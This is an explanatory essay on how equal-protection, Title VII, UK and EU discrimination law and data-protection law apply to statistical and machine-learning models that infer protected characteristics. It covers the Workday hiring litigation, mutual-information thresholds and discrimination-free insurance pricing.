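The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection works differently from Title VII. It binds governments, not private companies, and it lets a government defend some uses of a protected characteristic if its reasons are good enough.

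Helen Feeney repeatedly lost out on state jobs in Massachusetts, which put veterans who passed the civil service exam ahead of everyone else. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Over ten years, 54% of the men the state appointed were veterans, compared with 1.8% of the women. *Intent & Equal Protection* (1983) explains that she sued under the Constitution because Title VII exempts veterans' preferences.

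In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court upheld the state's hiring preference for veterans. The legislators knew whom it would exclude, but the Court held that this knowledge was not enough to show a discriminatory purpose. That requires choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

The "in spite of" argument is available only to people who use a criterion other than sex and accept its consequences for one sex. The Court considered the legislators' purpose only after finding that the rule itself classified people by military service, not sex. Justice Stevens pointed out that the preference disadvantaged 1,867,000 men along with 2,954,000 women. A state-owned bank that set rates by sex would have to defend the classification itself, even if its managers charged men more in spite of the effect on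 men.

Justice Marshall argued in dissent that legislators who want to help one group may also want to hold back another. He argued that when the effect is this lopsided, the state should have to prove that sex played no part. *Intent & Equal Protection* argues that after *Feeney* the intent standard was virtually useless for detecting race and gender discrimination.

When a government classifies people, the strength of the justification it needs depends on the characteristic it uses. Classification by race is presumptively invalid whatever the motive, and courts uphold it only with an extraordinary justification. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), universities defended their use of applicants' race as a means to the educational benefits of a diverse student body, and the Supreme Court ruled against them.

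Classification by sex must be closely related to an important objective, so accuracy matters but is not enough. Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Its best evidence was that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving and 0.18% of women the same age. Men were 11 times as likely to be arrested, but a rule that treated young men as drunk drivers was wrong about 98% of them. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Craig v. Boren* (1976). In a 1975 ruling on survivors' benefits, reprinted by the Social Security Administration, the Court accepted that men were more likely than women to be their families' main earners, but held that this generalisation could not justify the rule.

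Age gets the weakest protection. In *Vance v. Bradley* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered a law that made Foreign Service officers retire at 60, and asked only whether the age distinction was so unrelated to any legitimate purpose that it was irrational. Almost any accurate use of age as a means would pass that test.

### Britain and the European Union

The English town of Eastleigh let people swim free once they reached pensionable age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James, aged 61, had to pay 75p, and his wife did not. The council wanted to help people whose incomes had fallen when they retired. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held by three to two that this was direct sex discrimination under the Sex Discrimination Act. Lord Bridge asked whether Mr James would have been treated the same but for his sex.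 Lord Griffiths, who dissented, thought the council had charged him because he was not a pensioner and could presumably afford it.

In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009), Lord Phillips explained the disagreement. He said the "ground" of a decision can mean either the motive or the criterion, and that the majority in *James* had rightly looked only at the criterion. Eastleigh's motive was to help people with less money, but its criterion depended on sex. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* notes that two of his colleagues described using an inherently discriminatory criterion, whatever the motive, as one of two ways to establish direct discrimination.

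JFS was an oversubscribed Jewish school that gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish. It turned down a boy because his mother's conversion had not followed Orthodox requirements. The school's reasons were religious, but the test depended on descent through the mother, and a majority of the UK Supreme Court held that this was a racial criterion. Lord Phillips found the test unlawful but said he was not criticising the school on moral grounds. He thought English law might even be defective because it offers no general defence of justification for direct discrimination.

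The European Union's highest court ruled on the use of sex in insurance in *Test-Achats* (2011). A 2004 directive banned insurers from using sex to set individual premiums and benefits, but let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The court relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to strike out the exception, with effect from December 2012. It reasoned that an exception with no end date worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. The court did not say that statistics can never justify treating the sexes differently. Its adviser, Advocate General Kokott, had gone further and argued that insurers used sex because it was easier to record than the habits and circumstances that actually affect risk.

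### Uses that the law permits

Title VII lets an employer hire by sex, religion or national origin when the characteristic is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning one reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. Race can never qualify. Johnson Controls invoked this exception and lost, because the qualification must concern the ability to do the job, and fertile women could make batteries as well as anyone else. The possible extra cost of employing them did not justify excluding them either.

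Business necessity, a different defence, covers neutral practices that affect groups unequally, such as a strength test for firefighters. Congress specified in 1991 that it does not excuse intentional discrimination. In *Manhart*, outside parties argued that women's higher contributions were a business necessity because men would leave a plan that overcharged them. The Court found no sign that men were leaving, although the department had required equal contributions since 1975.

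British law also excuses direct discrimination only in defined circumstances. England and Wales had 94 hostels for men released from prison and only six for women, so women were far more likely to be placed far from home. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Coll) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), Lady Hale held that this was direct discrimination. An exception for single-sex services could excuse it only if the government showed that the arrangement was a proportionate means to a legitimate aim, but the government had never properly considered the effect on women. She added that saving money is a legitimate aim, but the savings must not themselves be discriminatory.

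The exception most relevant to the bank is the one for age in the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion, marital status or age, but it allows a scoring system to use age if the system is statistically sound and doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. Here Congress made accuracy a condition of lawful use. Legislators decide separately for each characteristic and setting whether accurate predictions are a defence, so *Manhart* doesn't express a general principle against it.

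### Race in kidney-function estimates

Doctors routinely use patients' sex and age, and few people object. Using race is more controversial, and the best-known dispute is about estimating kidney function. Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product from muscle, out of the blood. Doctors use its level to estimate the filtration rate, which is how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. In the studies behind the standard equations, Black participants had higher filtration rates on average than other participants with the same creatinine level. Nobody has established why. The equation published in 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

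American patients can generally start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. If the equation gives 18 before the adjustment, a patient recorded as Black gets 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 and can't start until her kidneys get worse.

In 2021 a task force of US kidney specialists recommended a new equation that leaves out race. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021), Inker and colleagues, who developed the equation, compared the alternatives with direct measurements. The table shows the median errors in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

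| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the adjustment | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Removing race widened the gap between the two groups' errors from 3.2 under the 2009 equation to 7.5 under the new one. For Black patients, the typical error is about the same size as before but is now an underestimate, which favors earlier diagnosis and earlier access to transplants. Low estimates also have drawbacks, since doctors may reduce or withhold drugs that the kidneys clear. Manski's argument that leaving out race can harm patients applies here, but so does the objection that race is a social category that doctors record inconsistently, and a crude stand-in for whatever causes the difference.

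A second blood test settles much of the dispute by reducing the need to use race. It measures cystatin C, a protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Inker and colleagues found that an equation using both substances, without race, was more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had smaller differences between the groups.

The 2021 equation still includes sex. If judging a patient by an accurate group average were wrong in itself, sex would have had to be removed too.

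### When is accurate use wrong?

In *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong?* (1992), Larry Alexander argues that the central wrong in discrimination is bias, the false judgement that some people have less moral worth than others. Someone who acts on that judgement fails to respect them. Using an accurate proxy involves no such judgement, so he thinks it is wrong only when it does too much social harm, for instance by entrenching a stereotype. On this view, the bank's use of sex is not wrong in itself, and the ruling in *Manhart* has to be justified as social policy.

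One possible reply draws on Arrow's model. If a group's average is low because employers shut its members out, a lender who relies on that average disadvantages them a second time because of that exclusion. A lender who knows this and does not care arguably disrespects them, even without believing anything false. Alexander can count the added burden as a social harm, but then the objection is to the effects and no longer to what the lender thinks.

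In *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong when and because it harms people, with harm to those who are already badly off counting for more. On this view, using a characteristic as an accurate predictor may be right or wrong depending on whom it harms. Charging men slightly more for loans might be acceptable, while charging a poor minority more on the basis of the same calculation might not be.

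His account has trouble explaining why discrimination is wrong when it does no harm. Suppose an employer turns down a Black applicant out of contempt, and the applicant promptly finds a better job. Most people would say the employer wronged him. A defender of the harm account can say that the employer showed a bad character, or that such conduct usually does harm, but neither reply explains why this applicant has a complaint.

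In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman argues that it is wrong to draw distinctions that demean people, which means treating them as moral inferiors from a position of some power. A school principal who seats pupils by surname demeans nobody, but one who sends the Black pupils to the back does, even if he only wants an efficient seating plan. Neither good intentions nor accuracy settles whether an act demeans, because its meaning depends on history and social context. Using a characteristic accurately as a means is therefore wrong in some settings and not in others. In *Manhart*, Justice Blackmun suggested that life expectancy was "a nonstigmatizing factor". If he was right, the women in that case have a weak complaint on Hellman's account, while Black borrowers whom a bank charged more would have a much stronger one.

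Hellman's account is harder to apply to a calculation that nobody sees. It does not require anyone to feel demeaned, because it depends on the best interpretation of an act, not on how people react to it. But it is unclear what meaning a number inside a network has. If a lender secretly charges a borrower more because of her race, she also seems to have been wronged before anyone finds out and interprets it.

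The reasoning in *Manhart* comes closest to a different idea, that people have a claim to be treated as individuals. Taken literally, this claim is too demanding because, as Lippert-Rasmussen points out in *We Are All Different* (2011), every prediction about a person generalises from other people. An employer who relies on exam results assumes that an applicant will perform like others with the same marks. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that treating people as individuals can require only that we use all the relevant information we can reasonably get, which may include statistics about their sex or race.

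Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), ties treating people as individuals to respecting their autonomy. To treat someone as an individual, we must give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has shaped her own life, where that evidence is relevant and available. We must also not predict her choices in a way that denies she can choose for herself. A bank that priced loans by sex and ignored applicants' repayment records would fail the first condition. One that considered their records carefully and also used sex as evidence could meet both, so using a characteristic as a means to an accurate prediction need not be disrespectful.

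This may excuse data-rich companies too easily. The more a lender knows about how applicants live, the more easily it meets the first condition, so surveillance would seem to count as a form of respect. A man who has repaid every loan on time would also still pay more because other men have defaulted. Eidelson can reply that the lender has given his record its due weight, but the Supreme Court did not accept a similar defense of the pension fund.

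## Does the law reach a characteristic that the model inferred for itself?

The Los Angeles pension fund in *Manhart* deliberately charged women more. The bank's managers removed sex from the data, but training produced a model that estimates it from purchases, though nobody at the bank chose to use it. Under US law, disparate treatment requires an intention to treat people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact requires no intention, but a company can defend a neutral practice as necessary to its business. The bank's model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its inputs are neutral but its scores depend on an estimate of sex.

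### Why the source of a feature's usefulness matters

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, treat cases like this as proxy discrimination, a special kind of disparate impact in which a neutral practice harms a protected group and is useful at least partly because it harms that group.

Their main example is a life insurer that uses a model to set higher premiums for members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. People who join are more likely to have a family history of those cancers, so membership is evidence about their genes. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer added genetic test results to the model, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy against people with the variants.

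The higher price also falls mostly on Black applicants, but Prince and Schwarcz do not count this as proxy discrimination by race. Assuming that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial gap in life expectancy, membership would still predict claims about as well if the insurer added race to the model. Its predictive power therefore does not come from its correlation with race, even though an auditor who compared premiums by race would find a large gap.

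The insurer that overcharged owners of red cars is a similar case. Car colour predicted accidents only because aggressive drivers were more likely to own red cars, so in Prince and Schwarcz's terms the pricing has a disparate impact by race but is not proxy discrimination.

This definition is similar to that of an instrumental intermediate, because both depend on why something helps the prediction. But this one does not require the model to estimate the characteristic. A simple scorecard that gives points for shopping at one store would qualify if the store mattered only as evidence of sex.

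Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three reasons why a protected characteristic might help.

| Kind | Why the characteristic predicts the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | It causes the outcome | The gene for Huntington's disease, which a model might infer from visits to a support group's website |
| Opaque | It stands in for something that nobody can yet measure well | Sex in car insurance, as a sign of how carefully young people drive |
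| Indirect | It stands in for something measurable that the model lacks | Sex in hiring for a job that requires height, when applications omit height |

The bank's model is of the indirect kind, because sex would be useless to it if it had employment data. Sex may also be becoming less useful to car insurers as more of them record how sharply customers brake. Most real cases are mixtures. Women live longer than men partly because of hormones, partly because they smoke less, and partly for social reasons that are hard to measure, so an insurer's model that inferred sex would be using it to account for all three causes at once.

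### Banning one proxy after another

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act forbids health insurers and employers to use genetic test results or obvious substitutes for them, such as family medical history or a visit to a genetic counsellor. Prince and Schwarcz think that banning a list of substitutes works against people who want to disguise discrimination, but not against a model with plenty of data. If the banned characteristic is still useful for prediction, training will reward the model for finding evidence of it in television viewing, spending or location records, possibly in combinations that no regulator would think to ban.

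They call this outcome "virtually inevitable" when no permitted data capture the same information more directly, but that is too strong a prediction for any particular model. The averaging formula shows that training rewards the inference only as far as the remaining features contain evidence of the characteristic. Ten extra features did not make up for the missing race variable in the diabetes study by Coots and colleagues, and their lending model still misjudged women's risk. Banning the best proxies can therefore make the model's guess less accurate, even if it can't prevent guessing.

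Prince and Schwarcz also doubt that disparate-impact law can fill the gap. A company can defend a practice by showing that it serves a business need, and a proxy that helps predict repayment serves one by definition. The person suing can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, but Prince and Schwarcz see no obvious way to find one that predicts as well.

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black, Logan Koepke and colleagues, is more hopeful on this point. Developers can usually train many about equally accurate models that treat groups differently, so a company that searches may well find a fairer one with little loss of accuracy. Brown and colleagues found such models among their networks for diagnosing an enlarged heart. But an equally accurate alternative is least likely to exist when the characteristic itself adds a lot of accuracy, the case that worries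 Prince and Schwarcz most.

The strongest remedy Prince and Schwarcz consider is to ban every input that the law has not approved. US health insurers may set premiums using only family size, area, age and smoking. California's car insurers must rely on driving record, mileage, experience and other factors that the state's insurance commissioner approves. Such bans leave little room for proxies, but they also leave little reason to use machine learning. Health insurers can still pursue healthy customers through advertising and the choice of benefits. Prince and Schwarcz doubt that the approach would suit most lending or hiring.

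The opposite remedy is to give models more data. This helps in indirect cases such as the bank's, although it reduces privacy. In causal and opaque cases, it may just give the model better proxies. Another remedy is to make companies disclose how protected groups fare, as US mortgage lenders already must. Suppose one employer pays for its workers' health insurance, a similar employer doesn't, and the first hires far fewer people who have had genetic tests. That pattern would suggest the first employer's model is inferring who will be expensive to insure.

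Regulators could also require a plausible causal explanation for the features a model relies on most, as New York began to do for life insurance in 2019. A feature can have a causal link to the outcome and still be a proxy, though Prince and Schwarcz argue otherwise. For example, smoking shortens lives, but in a model without sex it is also evidence that the customer is a man, so the weight the model gives to smoking can reflect both the effect of smoking and the customer's likely sex. Prince and Schwarcz's remaining proposal is to remove the proxy effect statistically, which requires the company to collect the characteristic it is not allowed to use.

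### Can there be disparate treatment without a person who intended it?

US courts already treat the use of some proxies as intentional discrimination. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man shortly before he would have earned a right to his pension. The Supreme Court held that this was not in itself age discrimination, because years of service and age are different. It would have been if the company had fired him because it assumed that workers close to a pension were older.

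Lawyers look to the people who build or use a model, because the model itself makes no assumptions in this sense. Prince and Schwarcz take the prevailing view that software cannot intend anything. They would count its discrimination as intentional only if someone built in a discriminatory aim or method, or knew the system was discriminating and kept using it. They note that Stephanie Bornstein disagrees and would treat some algorithmic discrimination as unlawful stereotyping, a form of disparate treatment.

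The leading test of these ideas is a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through Workday, whose software screens applicants for other employers, and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided which of Mobley's claims against Workday could go ahead if the facts he alleged were true. Workday argued that Mobley had never disclosed his race or age. Lin found it plausible that the software "could perceive" both from his CV, which showed a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and a graduation date of 1995.

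Lin nevertheless dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had alleged no facts to show that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. He had argued that the company knew about their effects, but under earlier rulings, knowing that a policy will hurt a group is not enough. Lin considered Workday's intent, not the software's, so her reasoning was narrower than Swisher's explanation that an algorithm has no intent. She said that Mobley could ask to restore the claims if he found evidence of such intent by Workday.

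Her order leaves open the case where a company knows how its model works internally. If the bank knows only that men get worse rates, it is in much the same position as the legislators in *Feeney*, who knew whom their rule would exclude. But if its engineers have changed the model's internal estimate of sex, seen the scores change, and decided to keep the model, the managers would know that they were setting rates by estimated sex. That looks much more like *Manhart*, and under *Bostock* it would not help them that they used sex only as a means to another goal. *Manhart* and *Bostock* were employment cases, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of sex.

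If courts accepted this distinction, a company would have a reason not to examine its own model. Companies that do examine their models can also keep the results private. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in May 2026 Lin ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so Workday did not have to hand it over. According to Swisher, Lin accepted that Workday's lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice, though Mobley might still be able to get the underlying records. For this reason, law firms now advise clients to run bias tests through their lawyers.

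### What remains of Mobley's case

Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed. She reasoned that a qualified applicant's rejection from more than 100 jobs, at a range of employers in different industries, pointed to Workday as the common factor. She also held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of applicants to it. Otherwise, a vendor could secretly screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers would not know and the law would not cover the vendor.

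In 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to represent other applicants aged 40 or over on the age claim. Workday replied that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants against disparate impact, and cited two appeals courts that had reached that conclusion, HR Dive reported. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal before the case ends. Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) that the two sides were still gathering evidence.

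A later claim, from a plaintiff who has had asthma and cancer, comes closest to addressing inference. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the complaint alleges hiring tools can detect signs such as medical leave, or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, and reject people for their "inferred health status". In June 2026 Lin let this claim go ahead too, without deciding whether Workday's software does this.

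Workday denies the allegations. The company said that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). If this describes the system's inputs, the system could still infer sensitive traits from them. For example, a gap in someone's employment history is a fact about their qualifications, but it may also be evidence of illness.

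### Federal agencies retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. A president cannot repeal a statute, so the order's effect on each disparate-impact rule depends on whether the rule comes from a statute.

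| Area | Main basis for disparate-impact claims | Federal action since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include them | The EEOC closed its pending disparate-impact cases |
| Housing | The Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 | In January 2026 the housing department proposed to delete its rules and leave the matter to the courts |
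| Lending | Largely a regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from the regulation |
| Federally funded programmes | Agencies' regulations | The Justice Department repealed its rules in December 2025, and HHS did so in July 2026 |

Workers and tenants can still sue on their own. People in federally funded programmes have lost more, because they depended on the agencies to enforce the Justice Department's race rules. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals could not enforce those rules in court. The bank's borrowers are also in a weak position, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact. Without the regulation's support, a borrower might have to prove that the bank intended to use sex.

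Prince and Schwarcz found that state insurance laws generally do not recognise disparate impact. Some states have since gone further. Under a 2021 Colorado law, insurers may not use outside consumer data or predictive models that correlate with race, sex or certain other characteristics if the harm to a group exceeds what the group's link to insurance costs would justify. This test resembles Ashurst and colleagues' measure of how much a model widens a gap already present in its labels. The law would prohibit a model that exaggerates a difference between groups, but it might allow one that infers race accurately and sets prices that match each group's costs.

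New York's insurance regulator told insurers in 2024 to test whether their models disproportionately harm protected groups and, if so, to look for alternatives. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and specifically from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Prince and Schwarcz's argument implies that the ban on discriminatory effects should prevent far more discrimination than the ban on zip codes.

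### Is an inferred characteristic direct discrimination in Europe?

Direct discrimination in Britain and the EU does not require a bad motive, as *James* and *JFS* showed, and a business usually cannot justify it. Indirect discrimination is roughly equivalent to disparate impact, and a business can justify it if it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Many European lawyers have assumed that algorithmic bias is indirect discrimination. Philipp Hacker, in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), classified most proxy discrimination as indirect and warned that companies could often justify it by pointing to accurate predictions.

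Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth challenge that assumption in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023). They argue that an algorithm can discriminate directly in two ways. It can apply a criterion that is inseparable from a protected characteristic, as Eastleigh council did when it used the state pension age. It can also reproduce the prejudice of the people whose decisions it learned from. For example, an experimental Amazon recruiting tool, since abandoned, learned from past CVs to mark down any that contained the word "women's" or came from graduates of two women's colleges. On their view, this should still count as direct discrimination even though no programmer wrote the rule.

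The difficulty is deciding how closely a trait must be linked to a protected characteristic before treating someone worse because of that trait counts as direct discrimination. Only women become pregnant, so the EU Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire someone because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. In *Lee v Ashers Baking* (2018), the UK Supreme Court found no direct discrimination when a bakery refused to make a cake with the slogan "Support Gay Marriage", because people of any sexual orientation may support gay marriage. Shopping habits are more like the slogan than like pregnancy, since many men shop at stores that mostly women use.

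But this comparison concerns the purchases, not the estimate the model makes from them. If a clerk read an applicant's card statement, decided that the applicant was probably a man, and charged more for that reason, it would not matter that some of the statement was ambiguous, or even that the clerk was wrong. British law also protects people from discrimination based on a characteristic they only appear to have. The Court of Appeal applied this rule in 2019 in the case of a police force that rejected an officer's request to transfer from another force because it wrongly believed her hearing loss would limit her work.

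A court could therefore treat an internal estimate of sex as perceived sex and find direct discrimination, even if the estimate draws on many purchases. This goes beyond the cases that Adams-Prassl and colleagues rely on, and a judge might well refuse to treat a number in a network as a perception. A borrower would also need evidence that the model makes the estimate and that the estimate changes the score, and would have little chance of getting it without access to the model.

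Another objection is that direct discrimination is too blunt a category. In the music test, a model that inferred students' sex from their names made the results less unfair to women as a group but lowered some men's scores. If every such inference were direct discrimination, the school generally could not defend the model by justifying its use, as it could under the rules on indirect discrimination. Adams-Prassl and colleagues see the lack of this defence as a reason to take direct discrimination seriously, because a company could no longer excuse a model just by showing that it is accurate.

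### When an inference becomes sensitive data

European privacy law can apply before anyone makes a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. A company needs a specific ground to process this data, such as the person's explicit consent.

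The EU Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 (2022) that these limits also cover data from which someone could deduce such a trait. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, and officials would have published parts of the declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. That name is not sensitive on its own, but alongside the declarant's name it can reveal sexual orientation, so the court treated it as special-category data.

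The court extended the idea in a 2023 case about Meta, holding that it makes no difference whether the information revealed is correct or whether the company wanted it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it also held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the customer is buying them for personal use. The bank could therefore be processing health data when it trains a model on pharmacy purchases, even though it cares only about repayment.

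If read broadly, these rulings could bring almost any detailed record within the special categories, because a capable model can find hints of religion or illness nearly everywhere. Under the UK data protection regulator's narrower guidance, it matters how certain the inference is and whether the organisation is making it deliberately. None of the three EU cases concerned an estimate that exists only in a network's activations and nobody reads.

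Sex and age are not special categories, so these rules would not stop the bank from estimating its customers' sex. Ordinary data protection duties and the ban on using sex to price loans would still apply.

Restricting sensitive data creates a problem for auditors, who need to know people's ethnicity to check how a model treats ethnic groups. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, in its original 2024 form, lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must also limit access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

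This permission covers testing and repair, not decisions about customers. It also left out developers of lower-risk systems and companies that use a system somebody else built. The European Commission's proposal for the Act's 2026 amendment sought to extend it to both groups.

### A threshold for shared information

Swisher would avoid the question of whether a model used a characteristic. He proposes that the law presume discrimination whenever a model's classifications reveal too much about who belongs to a protected group. He measures this with mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing the classification reduces uncertainty about the characteristic:

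*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) · log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

Here *X* is the characteristic, *Y* is the classification, and the sum covers every combination of their values. In his example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 White applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The mutual information is 0.278 bits, on a scale where 0 means the recommendation reveals nothing about race and 1 means it reveals race completely. He suggests a ceiling of perhaps 0.1 bits. A company whose model exceeded it would have to show a compelling interest and prove that no less discriminatory design would work.

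The test would help someone in Mobley's position because he would not need to prove intent, identify the responsible feature among hundreds, or look inside the software. Swisher adds that companies can usually calculate the figure from data they already have. That is doubtful in lending, because US rules generally stop lenders from asking about race except for mortgages. Coots and colleagues had to estimate borrowers' race from their names and locations.

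The test does not consider use, so it can flag a model that infers nothing. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to a lender that approves everyone who earns more than a fixed amount, and 80% of the men and 40% of the women earn more than that. The mutual information between sex and approval is 0.12 bits, so the law would presume proxy discrimination even though the rule uses only income and does not estimate sex. There may be good reasons to make the lender justify its rule, but they are the usual reasons for disparate-impact law.

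A test for association between a model's decisions and a characteristic can also miss a model that infers the characteristic. Datta and colleagues' masked decision tree infers race from zip codes but offers loans to equal shares of Black and White applicants, so the mutual information between its decisions and race is zero.

Less contrived cases also fall below the ceiling. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for ethnic minority applicants 6 percentage points more often than for otherwise identical White applicants. If the approval rates were 53% and 47%, with equal numbers in each group, the mutual information would be about 0.003 bits. That is far below 0.1, even though the experiment is strong evidence that ethnicity changed decisions.

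Swisher compares his threshold to the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a hiring practice as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. The four-fifths rule is much stricter. With two groups of equal size, selection rates of 50% and 39% fail it, yet the selection decision shares only 0.009 bits of information with group membership. If an employer selects half of all applicants, the rates have to be about 68% and 32% to reach Swisher's threshold of 0.1 bits.

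Small groups fare even worse. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, learning who belongs to it provides at most 0.081 bits, so a model could reject every member and accept everyone else without reaching the ceiling. Swisher suggests dividing the result by the uncertainty about the characteristic and setting a limit of 10%, which that model would exceed. But a model that accepted 30% of everyone else and nobody from the group would score only 6.3% and pass.

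A lower threshold would catch more of these models, along with many more that have inferred nothing. Swisher presents his numbers as illustrations and expects agencies to adjust them with experience. But no adjustment can let the measure distinguish a model that uses a characteristic from one that relies on a correlated fact, because both can produce the same decisions.

His second proposal could help with that. He would require companies to submit an assessment before using a model for important decisions such as hiring or lending, and to give the responsible agency the model's training data, features, design and test results. If the agency could also run the bank's model, it could go beyond calculating a threshold and change the internal estimate of sex to see whether the scores change.

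## Can the use be removed while the model still does its task?

The bank removed sex from its data, but the model learned to estimate it during training. Suppose a regulator tells the bank to stop using that estimate. The bank's engineers could change the formula that turns an applicant's features into a score, or edit the network's activations while it runs. Either can work, but may make the predictions less accurate.

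### A price that ignores the guess

Insurers have a simple version of the problem. Suppose an insurer's male customers cost it 200 a year on average and its female customers cost 100, whatever they drive. Half the customers own sports cars and half own family cars. Men own 80% of the sports cars, and women own 80% of the family cars. If the insurer leaves sex out of its model, the most accurate prices are:

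sports car: 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180

family car: 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120

The type of car has no effect on costs here. The whole price difference of 60 comes from what the car reveals about its owner's sex, so leaving sex out of the model's inputs has not removed the inference from the price.

Lindholm and colleagues take the inference out by changing the weights in the averaging formula. Let *μ*(*x*, *d*) be the average cost of customers with features *x* and protected characteristic *d*. The unaware price weights these costs by P(*d* | *x*), which is the guess about the customer. The discrimination-free price uses the same weights, P\*(*d*), for everybody:

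discrimination-free price = Σ *μ*(*x*, *d*) · P\*(*d*)

The usual choice for P\* is each group's share of all customers. Half of this insurer's customers are men, so both prices become 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150.

The formula keeps any effect the car itself has on the price. If sports cars cost 30 more to insure than family cars, for men and women alike, the unaware prices are 210 for a sports car and 120 for a family car. The discrimination-free prices are 180 and 150, which differ by 30.

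Men would still pay more on average (174 against 156), because more of them own sports cars. A stricter rule, called statistical parity, requires prices to be independent of sex, so it would forbid the extra 30. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* objects that such a rule treats insurers inconsistently. If a risk factor had the same effect on claims at two companies but happened to correlate with customers' sex at only one, only that company would have to stop using it.

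Discrimination-free prices may not cover the insurer's costs. Suppose women cost 100 in either car, while men cost 200 in a family car and 300 in a sports car. The average customer costs 190, but weighting men's and women's costs equally gives prices of 200 for sports cars and 150 for family cars, an average of 175. The insurer can fix this by choosing different weights, which Lindholm and colleagues allow. With a weight of 0.6 on men, the prices are 220 and 160, and the average is 190.

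Competition is harder to deal with. If a rival insurer offers family-car owners the unaware price of 120 from the first example, those owners have a reason to leave the insurer that charges 150. That insurer then keeps the sports-car owners, who pay 150 but cost 180 on average. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* lists this problem, known as adverse selection, among the questions that still need research.

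Without employment data, the bank can use purchases to predict default only through sex. The formula therefore gives every applicant the same risk, 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 10% = 8%, and purchases no longer help the bank distinguish between applicants.

### The remedy needs the attribute

To calculate a discrimination-free price, the insurer has to know how much men and women with the same features cost to insure. It can't learn this from records that omit sex. Once the model is trained, the insurer doesn't need to ask new customers for their sex, but it does need that information in the training data, and the law or its customers may not let it collect it.

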